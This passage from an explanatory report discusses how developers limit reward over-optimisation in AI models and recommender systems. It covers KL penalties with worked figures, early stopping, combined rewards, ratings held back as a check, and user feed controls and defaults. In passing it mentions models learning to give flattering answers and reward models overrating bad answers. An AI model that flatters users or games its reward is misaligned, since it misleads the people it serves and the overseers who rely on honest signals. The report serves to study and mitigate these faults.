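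If every available signal has faults, a developer can also limit how far the system goes to maximise it. A common method is the penalty from section 7 for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the best policy, as Li and colleagues set out, gives each answer a probability proportional to

its probability under the reference policy × e^(reward / λ)

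Suppose the reference policy gives a bad answer one time in 1,000, and the reward model overrates it by 3 points compared with every other answer. With λ = 1, the bad answer's share rises to 2%. With λ = 0.5 it rises to 29%, and with λ = 0.25 to 99%. The penalty protects against a fault only if λ is large enough for the size of the fault, which nobody knows in advance. A large λ also limits the increase in answers that deserve their high reward. And if the reference policy already gives flattering answers, as many of the models in section 7 did before preference training, staying close to it keeps them.

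Stopping early is simpler, but the reward can't show the developer when to stop. In some of their experiments, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert judgements every 50 steps and updated the proxy once the expert's scores had clearly fallen. These checks and the choice between proxies took most of the expert judgements in those experiments. Waiting wasn't a good alternative because they found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse and began at different points in different runs.

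Combining several rewards can help if their faults differ. In a weighted sum, however, a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another, so a falsehood could outrank a truth if it were popular enough. YouTube avoids this in some cases by letting raters' judgements of accuracy override the other signals. For example, it demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even if viewers report being very satisfied with them. Arab News had reported worries that ranking by satisfaction would trap people in bubbles of misinformation. The override deals with part of that problem, but it gives the company and its raters more power over what people see. Developers could also add a penalty for predicted changes in users' tastes, like the one Carroll and colleagues tested in simulation.

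A company can also keep a signal out of training and use it only to check the result. A chatbot's developer might train on expert judgements and monitor users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A sudden fall in the ratings could reveal a fault, and a sudden rise might be a sign of flattery. Because the ratings aren't used in training, the model isn't directly trained to raise them. OpenAI's promise to let signs of bad behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good, relies on the same separation between training and checking.

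The separation weakens if the company keeps choosing whichever version has the best ratings, because it is then optimising for ratings. Even if ten versions are equally good, the one with the highest rating will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. A signal works better as a check when the company uses it to reject bad versions than to choose the best one.

### Letting users choose

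Platforms could also give users more control over what they see, through buttons such as "see less like this" or a switch to a chronological feed. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to help correct its recommendations. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of people use such controls, not counting the option to follow accounts. On one platform, making a control easier to find increased its use as much as tenfold.

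Rare signals can improve a reward. When Facebook trained a model on actions such as closing a post with the X in its corner, and used the predictions in ranking, the "worth your time" survey score rose 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell 8% to 10%. But people also use controls to hurt others, such as by reporting posts they disagree with, so platforms sometimes limit how much one person's reports count.

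Few people change their settings, so the default largely determines what they get. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Rules that give people a choice have the same problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, but people have to select it. A 2022 study estimated that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had turned off its algorithmic feed. If Europeans switch at a similar rate, at least 90% will keep the default feed. New York's law for under-18s (section 6) changes the default instead. Neither law specifies what reward a platform's ranking system may use for the people who keep it.
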